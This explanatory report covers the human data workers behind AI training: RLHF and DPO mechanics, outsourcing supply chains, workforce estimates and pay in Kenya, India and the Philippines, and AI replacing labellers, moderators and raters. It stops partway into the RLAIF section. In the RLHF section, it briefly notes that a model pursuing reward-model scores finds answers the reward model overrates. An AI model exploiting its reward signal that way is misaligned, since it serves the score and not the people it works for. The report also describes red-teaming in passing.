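# Who supplies human feedback for AI training as AI automates the outsourced work

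## What is human feedback, and who is paid to give it?

Human feedback consists of the examples and judgments that people supply to teach an AI model which outputs its developer wants. Most of these people are paid. A data worker is anyone paid to label, sort, moderate, write or judge the data behind an AI system, and a rater is a data worker who judges a model's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two answers. Outsourcing firms in Kenya, India and the Philippines have employed many data workers, and AI systems now do part of their work. Whether a change in this workforce also changes the models depends on how individual judgments are used in training.

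### One prompt, from the first answer to the trained model

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict what text comes next. The resulting "base model" continues a text even where a user would want an answer. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a strong base model receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some stray calendar facts. A model with further training answers in two sentences.

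Much of that further training derives from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a family of models built shortly before ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the steps with a real prompt from PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to several chatbots. In it, a user asks who the South African president is.

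First, a person writes a good answer, and the developer trains the base model to imitate it. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for it.

The next kind of feedback is the preference comparison, which records that a person chose one answer over another for the same prompt. In the PRISM example, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. The record doesn't include the rater's reasons, so it would look the same whether they chose that answer because it was right, longer or more careful. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker than judging each pair separately because a ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

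From these records the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B for the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with e about 2.718, turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73 and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, because adding ten points to every answer's score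 would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The formula uses a single r for all raters, which assumes that they share the same underlying preferences. Liu and colleagues point out that raters in fact differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. When two groups of raters disagree, the fitted score falls between their views, closer to the group that supplied more of the comparisons. Disagreement is common, and OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement will have been random error, which differs from rater to rater and shrinks when the developer averages over many judgments. Averaging does not remove shared errors, which raters make in the same direction, so the reward model learns them as if they were quality.

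The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The language model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part at this point; the 31,000 or so prompts that OpenAI used here carried no human labels at all. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what raters saw, and a language model that chases the score without restraint will find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about the best possible model under such a penalty:

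new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is one possible answer to a given prompt. The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives that answer, and the new probability is the chance after training. exp(r(y)/β) is e raised to the power r(y)/β, where r(y) is the answer's score and β is a positive number that sets how strict the penalty is. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by a constant, usually written Z, gives the actual probabilities, which add up to 1 across all answers to the prompt.

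Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to say Zuma as to give the Ramaphosa answer, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher. With β = 1, the odds shift by a factor of e², about 7.4, making the Ramaphosa answer 3.7 times as likely as Zuma. With β = 10, the factor is only 1.2, so Zuma remains more likely. Real training only approximates this optimum. In the formula, raters' judgments multiply the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero however much raters would have liked it.

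Direct preference optimization rearranges the second formula so that the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one replaces its score. Putting this ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant Z, so the developer can train the language model directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The raters' work stays the same, and the developer must still choose the raters, write their instructions, check their work and combine their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of the raters' role, therefore applies nearly all of its analysis to both methods.

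Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons behind that result. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. The researchers shaped those preferences by writing the instructions, and during training they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A preference comparison therefore reflects both the rater's own preferences and the developer's instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

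Developers now keep renewing the preference data, reward models and safety policies instead of running the RLHF recipe once from start to finish, according to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lambert writes that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches while developer and supplier work out what they want. RLHF is now one of several methods, alongside AI feedback (judgments from another AI system) and verifiable rewards (scores from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests).

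### Four kinds of work

Only some data workers compare two chatbot answers. The largest group of tasks is labelling images and text, such as drawing a box around every pedestrian in a street scene or marking whether a product review is positive. Each label describes what is in the data and is used to train a model to recognise the same thing.

Content moderation means deciding whether material posted online breaks a platform's rules. The platform can also keep these decisions as training examples. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found people in Brazil doing similar work for Meta through the data-work company Appen. They classified posts and advertisements, many about politics or the country's floods, for about $0.10 each, and were expected to complete 40 an hour. Some used ChatGPT for help, so its judgments went into labels that Meta was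 paying people to make.

Labelling harmful text for a safety filter can feel the same as content moderation to the worker, who reads violent or sexual passages all day and assigns each to a category. But the developer uses the labelled passages to train a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, rather than to take down posts. The classifier then flags similar text on its own.

Raters judge model answers, but their work overlaps with the other kinds more than the job titles suggest. OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for sexual content, violent content and the denigration of protected groups, and then ranked the answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model and the ticked boxes to measure how the finished models behaved. It also tested prospective raters on a skill moderators use, spotting harmful content. It chose contractors partly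 by how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

### How a label reaches a chatbot, and when it does not

A preference comparison has the shortest way, through the reward model or straight into the language model. Other labels travel by detours.

One of these routes is the choice of training text. Developers can use a classifier built from data workers' labels to choose which documents a model is trained on. Anthropic says in its documentation for its Claude 4 models, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, that it cleaned and filtered its data with methods including "deduplication and classification". The documentation does not specify what the classifiers looked for or who labelled their examples, so it shows that workers' labels could affect the choice of training text, but little about who uses them that way.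 Labels can also do harm here. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attempts to make language models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups.

A classifier can also run separately from the language model and block a user's request or a finished answer. The labeller's decisions then affect what users see without training the language model.

Human feedback reaches AI models least directly through online platforms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI developers disclose, reports that developers license text from these platforms and train on what their own users write. Where moderators have removed posts, the remaining text reflects their decisions. This is an inference from how the data flows, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

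Image labelling and content moderation often contribute nothing to language models. The boxes labellers draw around pedestrians are used to train a car's vision system. A moderator's decision to delete a post stays inside the platform unless someone reuses the decision, or the classifier trained on it, for a language model. So the number of moderators or image labellers in Nairobi or Manila is a poor guide to how many people there have shaped a chatbot's manners or opinions.

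### From the developer to the worker

Developers get human data through four channels, and large ones use several at once. Some of the data comes from in-house staff. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors". It says elsewhere that it engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour).

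An outsourcing firm employs or contracts data workers, often in an office with shifts and supervisors, and sells their work to the developer. A crowd platform offers tasks online to a large pool of independent contractors and pays them by the task. An expert marketplace recruits professionals, such as doctors or programmers, as contractors to write and judge training material.

Silva's report *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, mapped these intermediaries using press reports, union statements and company publications. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 of them. Amazon used 18, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many of these firms recruit worldwide, so the location of their headquarters is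 a poor guide to where the work happens. The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. SOMO classes Mercor, which is known for recruiting professionals, as a crowd platform alongside Clickworker and Scale AI.

Intermediaries depend more on the technology companies than the technology companies depend on them. A single technology company can account for 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue, whereas the technology companies spread their contracts and can move them. The technology companies also own stakes in some suppliers. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and at least nine other data-work companies have taken investment from one or more of the five technology companies. Their cloud businesses also sell human labour. For example, an Amazon customer can send items for human review to a pool that Amazon puts at over 500,000 contractors, or pick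 an outside vendor from its marketplace. Silva found that Amazon screens those vendors for security, but found no sign that it screens them for working conditions.

The report's account of those conditions relies on Fairwork, a research project that scores digital labour platforms. It had assessed only four of the 30 companies. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and two guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen replied that it has since raised its rates to at least local minimum-wage levels, and Scale AI called the scoring too subjective. Four firms are a small sample of an industry of almost 500, so the scores are better evidence about those four than about data work as a whole.

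Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a woman who worked nights in Nairobi on Meta's AI systems until April 2026, for about $230 a month before tax. Her employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. She said that she worked in Meta's software, that Meta's system logged her productivity and bathroom breaks, and that Sama only tracked attendance. In other cases the contract passes through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, argues that companies organise the work in such layers deliberately. Workers further down the subcontracting chain may not know who they are working for. Dias found that many projects were listed under nicknames, named no client and required workers to sign a confidentiality agreement.

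Little public information exists about who supplies human feedback. In the Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM scores developers on whether they disclose where their new human-generated data comes from, what instructions its makers received, and how, where and for what pay those people work. It gave Anthropic no points on any of the three, though it credited the company with publishing wellbeing standards for crowd workers. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services used for their models. SOMO's count of 30 intermediaries covers all kinds of data work, from street scenes to chatbot answers, and public records do not show how many of them supply the preference comparisons that train a reward model.

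## How much of the feedback has come from Kenya, India and the Philippines?

There is little published evidence that chatbots learned their values from workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, though accounts of the AI industry often say they did. A handful of Filipinos and at least one Indian were among the raters for InstructGPT, and workers in Nairobi labelled harmful text for OpenAI. The preference comparisons whose origin is clearest came from Americans, and developers have said almost nothing about where the raters for their later models live.

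### How many data workers are there?

Nobody has counted the world's data workers. Published estimates run from about 400,000 to 435 million, mostly because they count different people.

The highest estimates come from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* and cover online gig workers of every kind, including web designers and translators. The report first added up the registered users of online work platforms, predicting missing numbers from web traffic and correcting for people with several accounts. This gave 154 million people, of whom roughly 50 to 60 million seemed to be active. The second estimate came from a survey of internet users in 17 countries who had mistyped a web address or landed on a disused site. Anyone who had done a short online job in the past year counted as a gig worker, and scaling up the answers gave a total of 435 million. In Vietnam and the Philippines, this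 method gave more than four times as many gig workers as estimates from official labour surveys, although the results were much closer for people whose main job was online work.

At the other end, Alok Aggarwal, head of the AI company ScryAI, estimated in ETtech's *Indian gig workers toil at frontlines of AI revolution* (2024) that there were more than 400,000 annotators worldwide. He expected the number to double every three years and reach almost 6 million by 2040. Doubling at that rate would give about 16 million, so the forecast is rough at best.

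The worldwide figure of 400,000 annotators is also hard to reconcile with estimates for single countries. The Gentle Light's news summary *Rural India powers global AI models* cites a ScryAI estimate of 200,000 or more annotators in rural India alone. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. Together, these two groups would make up almost all of the worldwide total, leaving hardly anyone in Kenya, the Philippines or the rest of India.

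Other estimates for India are lower. The staffing company TeamLease told ETtech in 2024 that the country had 20,000 full-time annotators and another 50,000 freelancing on international platforms. A report by NASSCOM, India's software industry association, had already given the same total, 70,000, for the 2020 financial year. Either the workforce did not grow during the boom that followed ChatGPT, or the two estimates share a source.

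The usual figure for the Philippines is 2 million people. A Washington Post investigation attributed it to informal government estimates of "crowdwork", according to Pharmacy Daily, an Australian trade newsletter. A columnist interviewed for that investigation gave a similar number in the Manila Bulletin's *Digital sweatshops*, but for Filipino online freelancers of all kinds. The 2 million therefore probably includes many people who have never labelled data. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for Germany's development agency, puts the number of content moderators working for Western platforms in the Philippines in the tens of thousands.

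Kenya has no reliable count of its data workers. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found 17 companies that sell data work from the continent, but knew of no official statistics on the workers. They list 410,000 employees for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya, which look like the parent companies' worldwide payrolls. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives smaller numbers that are easier to interpret. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, has 1,100 members and says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. These numbers suggest a workforce in the tens of thousands, though some of the people the association trained may do data work only occasionally.

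None of the estimates separates raters from people who draw boxes around cars in images. We would learn little about preference data even from an accurate count of data workers, because a small group can produce a lot of it. OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

### What developers have published about their raters

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. It could not legally hire them by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. Later, 19 of the contractors answered its voluntary, anonymous survey.

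Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5%, and nobody was Kenyan. These percentages fit 18 answers, including four from Filipinos and one from an Indian.

Some later descriptions make the group look more Southeast Asian than it was. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the documents developers published about six families of models, states that 53% of the raters were based in Southeast Asia. But 53% was the share who chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, and OpenAI's table gives nationalities, not places of residence. The ethnicity table has no row for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest label. That would explain why ten people chose "Southeast Asian" when only four gave their nationality as Filipino.

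More than half of the contractors did not state a nationality. If there were exactly 40 contractors, between 10% and 65% could have been Filipino, and between 0% and 55% Kenyan. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey does not rule them out.

A count of raters by country would still not show how much feedback came from each, because some raters can supply far more comparisons than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 raters. Anthropic hired roughly half of them through Upwork and half from among US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd platform. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They chose to take on more work, and they were paid by the task, which rewarded speed.

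Chalkidis describes the whole pool of workers as US-based. It was 68% White and split almost evenly between men and women, and more than 70% had a university degree. Anthropic favoured the most prolific workers and, unlike OpenAI, did not select them for agreement with its researchers. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so Americans' own views could shape this dataset unusually directly. Anthropic released about 160,000 of the comparisons to the public.

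Other projects of the period show the same tendency. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to provoke its models into bad behaviour. Of these workers, 79% were White and 66% had at least a college degree, twice the share in the US population. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. OpenAI's raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had a range of nationalities but were more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, describes a US pool for safety annotation and acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers.

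All of these papers describe models that newer ones have long since replaced, but they are still the most detailed accounts available, because developers became less open as their products became more valuable. Chalkidis compared documents published up to August 2025, including system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. For GPT-4 and its successors, OpenAI gave no information about how it hired or selected raters. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, without saying whether these included preference comparisons. Anthropic disclosed that it had used some human feedback in languages other than English for Claude 2, and its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention its use of data-work platforms. None of these documents gives the number of raters or the countries where they lived.

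### What OpenAI bought in Nairobi

Kenya's reputation as the place where workers trained ChatGPT to avoid harmful responses comes largely from one contract. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI paid Sama, an outsourcing firm that also worked for Meta, to have people in Nairobi label harmful material. Billy Perrigo revealed the arrangement in TIME in January 2023 and reported that the workers earned less than $2 an hour. The news site Context reported that the material included hate speech and images of violence and sexual abuse. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), a policy brief by researchers at the International Labour Organization, adds that the work was meant to keep violent, sexist and racist responses out of ChatGPT, and that it left people "mentally scarred".

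This was labelling for a safety filter, not preference comparison. Such labels can help determine what a chatbot will not say, but not how long its answers should be or how it should discuss a contested election.

Personal values still influence labelling somewhat. Two people with opposite views on abortion would probably both label a death threat as a threat, but they might disagree about when a harsh remark about a religion becomes hate speech. Labellers can decide many of these cases using the client's definitions, but they have to use their own judgment for the rest. The Nairobi workers may therefore have affected how ChatGPT's filters handled some borderline content, though this is a much smaller influence on the product than people commonly credit them with.

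Ranking answers and labelling harmful material are easy to confuse because OpenAI bought both kinds of work at about the same time. A small international group ranked answers for InstructGPT, while a separate workforce at Sama labelled harmful material. Pay comparisons sometimes add to the confusion. GIZ contrasts the Kenyans' pay with the roughly $15 an hour that US contractors earned for "similar work" on ChatGPT, but does not specify what the Americans did. Kenya's lower wages surely explain much of the gap, but some of it could reflect differences between the jobs.

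### The people who do the work

The newest survey from Kenya is one of the smallest, with 57 responses. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay, and the Data Labelers Association gathered them in the months around Meta's withdrawal, when many data workers feared for their jobs. About half of the respondents were women, most had a bachelor's degree, and the average age was around 27.

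In the month before the survey, the women earned an average of about 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer, and the men about 26,100 (roughly $200). After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of living and working costs. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month. The women spent an average of 20 hours a month on unpaid tasks, such as training and looking for the next job.

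Pidoux and colleagues reached a somewhat different group through the African Content Moderators Union. Of their 81 respondents, 78 were or had been content moderators, and only three had done only labelling. Nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya, and many had worked for Sama. More than four in five were unemployed when they answered, so people with grievances may be over-represented. About 59% of those who answered the question on pay had earned between $251 and $500 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Contracts were short, with 24% lasting less than three months and 35% between six months and a year, and 11% of the respondents had no contract.

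AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on another worker survey, which reached people through Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The article does not give the number of respondents, so its testimonies cannot show how common the experiences they describe are. Several people described being "on the bench", meaning they waited months without pay while the employer expected them to stay available. Software scored their speed and accuracy, and the scores affected bonuses and contract renewals. One former moderator came from Tigray in Ethiopia and had to judge footage of the war there, at a pace that left little time for ambiguous cases.

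India and Kenya can be compared directly, because researchers from the International Labour Organization and their partners surveyed workers in both countries in 2022. The average age in both was between about 27 and 32. More than half of the Indian workers, and 40% to 50% of the Kenyans, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They rarely needed this education. One Indian who labelled medical scans told the researchers that she relied on the biology she had learned in her tenth year of school. Rani and colleagues give the following hourly pay:

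| Country and type of work | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| India, crowd platforms | $3.70 | $1.70 |
| India, outsourcing firms | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Kenya, crowd platforms | $1.10 | $0.80 |
| Kenya, outsourcing firms | $1.10 | $1.10 |

Rani and colleagues conclude from this that outsourcing firms pay no better than platforms. That is true of mean hourly earnings, but in both countries the median worker at an outsourcing firm earned more per hour than the median platform worker. A minority of well-paid people raises the mean on the platforms, especially in India. Formal employment brought few other advantages, since only a small proportion of the workers had salaried jobs with formal contracts.

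No comparable survey seems to exist for the Philippines, where most of the evidence comes from journalists and labour groups. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines* summarises interviews with people who worked through Scale AI's Remotasks platform. They were freelance contractors without a guaranteed minimum wage. Some said the platform had withheld payments without explanation, and others said it had closed their accounts when they complained. GIZ says some Philippine employers penalise a whole team when one member misses a target, for example by cancelling days off.

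The 19 people who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey gave a much happier account. Seventeen agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, and none disagreed. They had passed a selective test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Their answers don't disprove the complaints from Remotasks, but they suggest that raters on a small research project can have a very different job from other data workers in the same country.

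Data workers in both poorer and richer countries tend to be young and have university degrees. In the Oxford Economics survey of US annotators, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree and about two-thirds were under 44. The two groups differ more in their other options. In the US survey, 94% combined annotation with other professional or academic activities, whereas Rani and colleagues found that many graduates in India and Kenya had turned to data work because they could not find well-paid jobs.

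Less is known about the workers' languages. GIZ names widespread English as one reason companies send work to India, and WageIndicator gives the same reason for Kenya. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, including the parts that Filipino and Bangladeshi raters judged. The main surveys do not report which languages respondents grew up speaking, or how many had ever compared two chatbot answers.

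### Tracing preference comparisons to a country

Based on the Mechanical Turk figures, at least 80% of the regular raters' comparisons for Anthropic's 2022 models came from the United States, and all of them did if Chalkidis is right about the whole pool. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI published no breakdown by rater, so outsiders can't assign any of these comparisons to a country. If the 18 people who gave a nationality had all done equal amounts of work, and the other contractors had resembled them, about 28% of the comparisons would have come from Filipinos and Indians. Both assumptions are doubtful. Raters can share the work very unevenly, as Anthropic's did.

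For later models, no country's share has been published, because the documents that Chalkidis examined do not include the raters' locations. The total number of comparisons is also missing, so even a leaked figure for one supplier would not be enough to calculate a percentage.

News reports and workers' accounts identify a few of the places where this work is done. Silva describes US workers at Appen who trained the Google model now called Gemini and won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, a year before Google ended the contract in 2024. Other Americans worked on Gemini for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, and staff at Covalen in Dublin do AI training for Meta. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan with eight years in data labelling, told WageIndicator that he had prompted the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Kenyans have therefore done some chatbot work beyond the Sama contract, but his account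 does not show whether it included preference comparisons or how many others did the same.

These scattered cases do not show that Kenya, India and the Philippines supplied most of the preference data for any chatbot, though the three countries may have done so for models released since 2022. The outsourcing firms and platforms probably have some of the missing information in their records, because they need to know where their workers are to pay them.

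## Which parts of the work has AI taken over?

AI systems now label text, moderate posts and choose between chatbot answers, usually for a small fraction of what people charge. People still correct difficult labels, review some moderation appeals, write the tests and criteria used in automatic scoring, and make some of the choices between answers. Anthropic and Google do not publish how much of the feedback for their current models comes from people.

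### Drafts that workers correct

In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and a worker accepts or changes it. For a street scene, the model draws boxes around pedestrians and the worker corrects any misplaced edges. Many projects also use the model to select which items people review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling historical documents, describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model labels everything and gives each label a confidence score. People review only the labels with low scores, so they miss any wrong labels with high scores.

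The time a model saves on labelling varies. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), labelling 64 stories took 24 hours with a model's help, against an estimated 69 hours by hand. The faster models took 10 to 30 minutes to label all 64, so people presumably spent most of the 24 hours preparing and checking. But *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which people who saw a model's labels felt more confident and worked no faster. They also tended to defer to the model's suggestion, an effect called anchoring. To counter this, the paper's method shows reviewers two conflicting outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept.

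Pre-labelling also saves little if workers have to reconsider most of the draft labels. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 workers from the crowd platform Prolific checked existing labels on 435 pieces of legal evidence and adjusted 229 of them, or 53%. They still rated the labels 4.63 out of 7 on average, so some of the adjustments were probably small.

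### Language models as text labellers

A language model can also label text without a worker. The developer writes a prompt containing the category definitions and the text, then records the model's answer. Older classifiers first had to learn from thousands of examples labelled by data workers.

Researchers usually test these labels by measuring how well they agree with human ones. Because two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, many studies report kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

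κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 10% of posts as harmful. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of posts, mostly because both left them unmarked. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

Models do as well as people on some tasks but not on others. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of texts about car features, a model and a human annotator checked the same 1,301 items and reached a κ of 0.68. Pairs of people reached 0.64, but only 108 items had two human annotators, so the paper claims only that the model is as reliable as one additional person. On the Mandarin stories, people agreed with each other more closely (0.87) than with any of the four models (0.53 to 0.79). *Universal NER v2* (2026) tested three models on marking names in 19 multilingual datasets,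 and the models generally fell short of human annotators too.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 14 labelling tasks from published political science. Agreement between models and human coders closely followed agreement among the coders, and was lower on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. The researchers also recruited 165 American crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts and agreed with the human coders less than the models did. This suggests that a model can replace an online crowd more easily than a trained coder.

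Using a model doesn't fix a badly defined task, however. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models labeled evaluative language, meaning words that express approval or disapproval. Agreement was too low for either set of labels to train a reliable classifier. The guidelines were unclear about whether implicit judgments counted, and none of the human annotators was a native English speaker.

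Developers have a strong financial reason to use models where they are good enough. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

### Content moderation at Meta

Platforms have long combined automated moderation with human review. A typical system estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, removes the clearest violations and sends uncertain cases to people. A large language model can take over some of these cases because it can apply a written policy to a post unlike any it has seen before.

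In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy such AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

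The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. That is much less than half of all moderation decisions, because automated systems already handled many posts without human review. Accounts differ on what Meta's next target, 90%, covers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took it to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. But The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) and the Chinese summary both limit it to specific content formats.

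Evidence on the quality of these decisions is mixed. In November, Meta said its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) includes this statement, but also reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who lost accounts by mistake often could appeal only to another AI system, despite Meta's assurance in March.

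Both sides could be right. An average can hide poor results in smaller languages, and a system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total if it makes more decisions. For example, making about 15% more decisions would cancel out a 13% fall in the error rate. Meta did not explain in its March announcement how it determined which decisions were mistakes, so outsiders cannot check its comparison with human moderators.

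### How AI feedback becomes a training label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic used AI feedback instead of raters' choices to make a model less harmful. They taught helpfulness with 135,296 comparisons made by humans and harmlessness with 182,831 comparisons made by AI.

Anthropic first improved the answers it was going to compare. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the original answer recommended an app, and the rewrite called the plan an invasion of privacy. Further training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful model, which generated the answers for comparison.

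They created each AI label in four steps:

1. The less harmful model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and closer to what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
3. Another language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and both answers, followed by an unfinished sentence: "The answer is".
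4. The program reads the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B as the next text, and divides each by their sum.

Suppose the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15. The label is then 0.60/0.75, or 0.8 in favour of A. An ordinary human comparison would record only that the rater chose A, but this label also records how strongly the model favoured it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.8 means A's score is 1.39 points higher than B's. The reward model learns from many such labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human feedback.

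In another version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before it chose. The reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label trains the preference model to score the favored response only 0.41 points above the other.

Crowd workers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the test favoured AI feedback, because the raters who produced the human labels had worked under different instructions. Those raters had often rewarded evasive refusals, while Anthropic told the new evaluators to prefer the answer that explained its refusal when two answers were equally harmless.

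Anthropic could now change its training goals by editing the principles and generating new labels, without asking raters to judge everything again. The written principles also gave it more direct influence over the model's values. Human judgments still affected training through the helpfulness data and through the feedback model that reasoned in writing, which had been trained on human preferences.

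### Comparing AI feedback with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether AI and human labels for the same answers would produce equally good models, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. Their paper was *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices by Google's PaLM 2 language model, then used each to train a chatbot or summariser.

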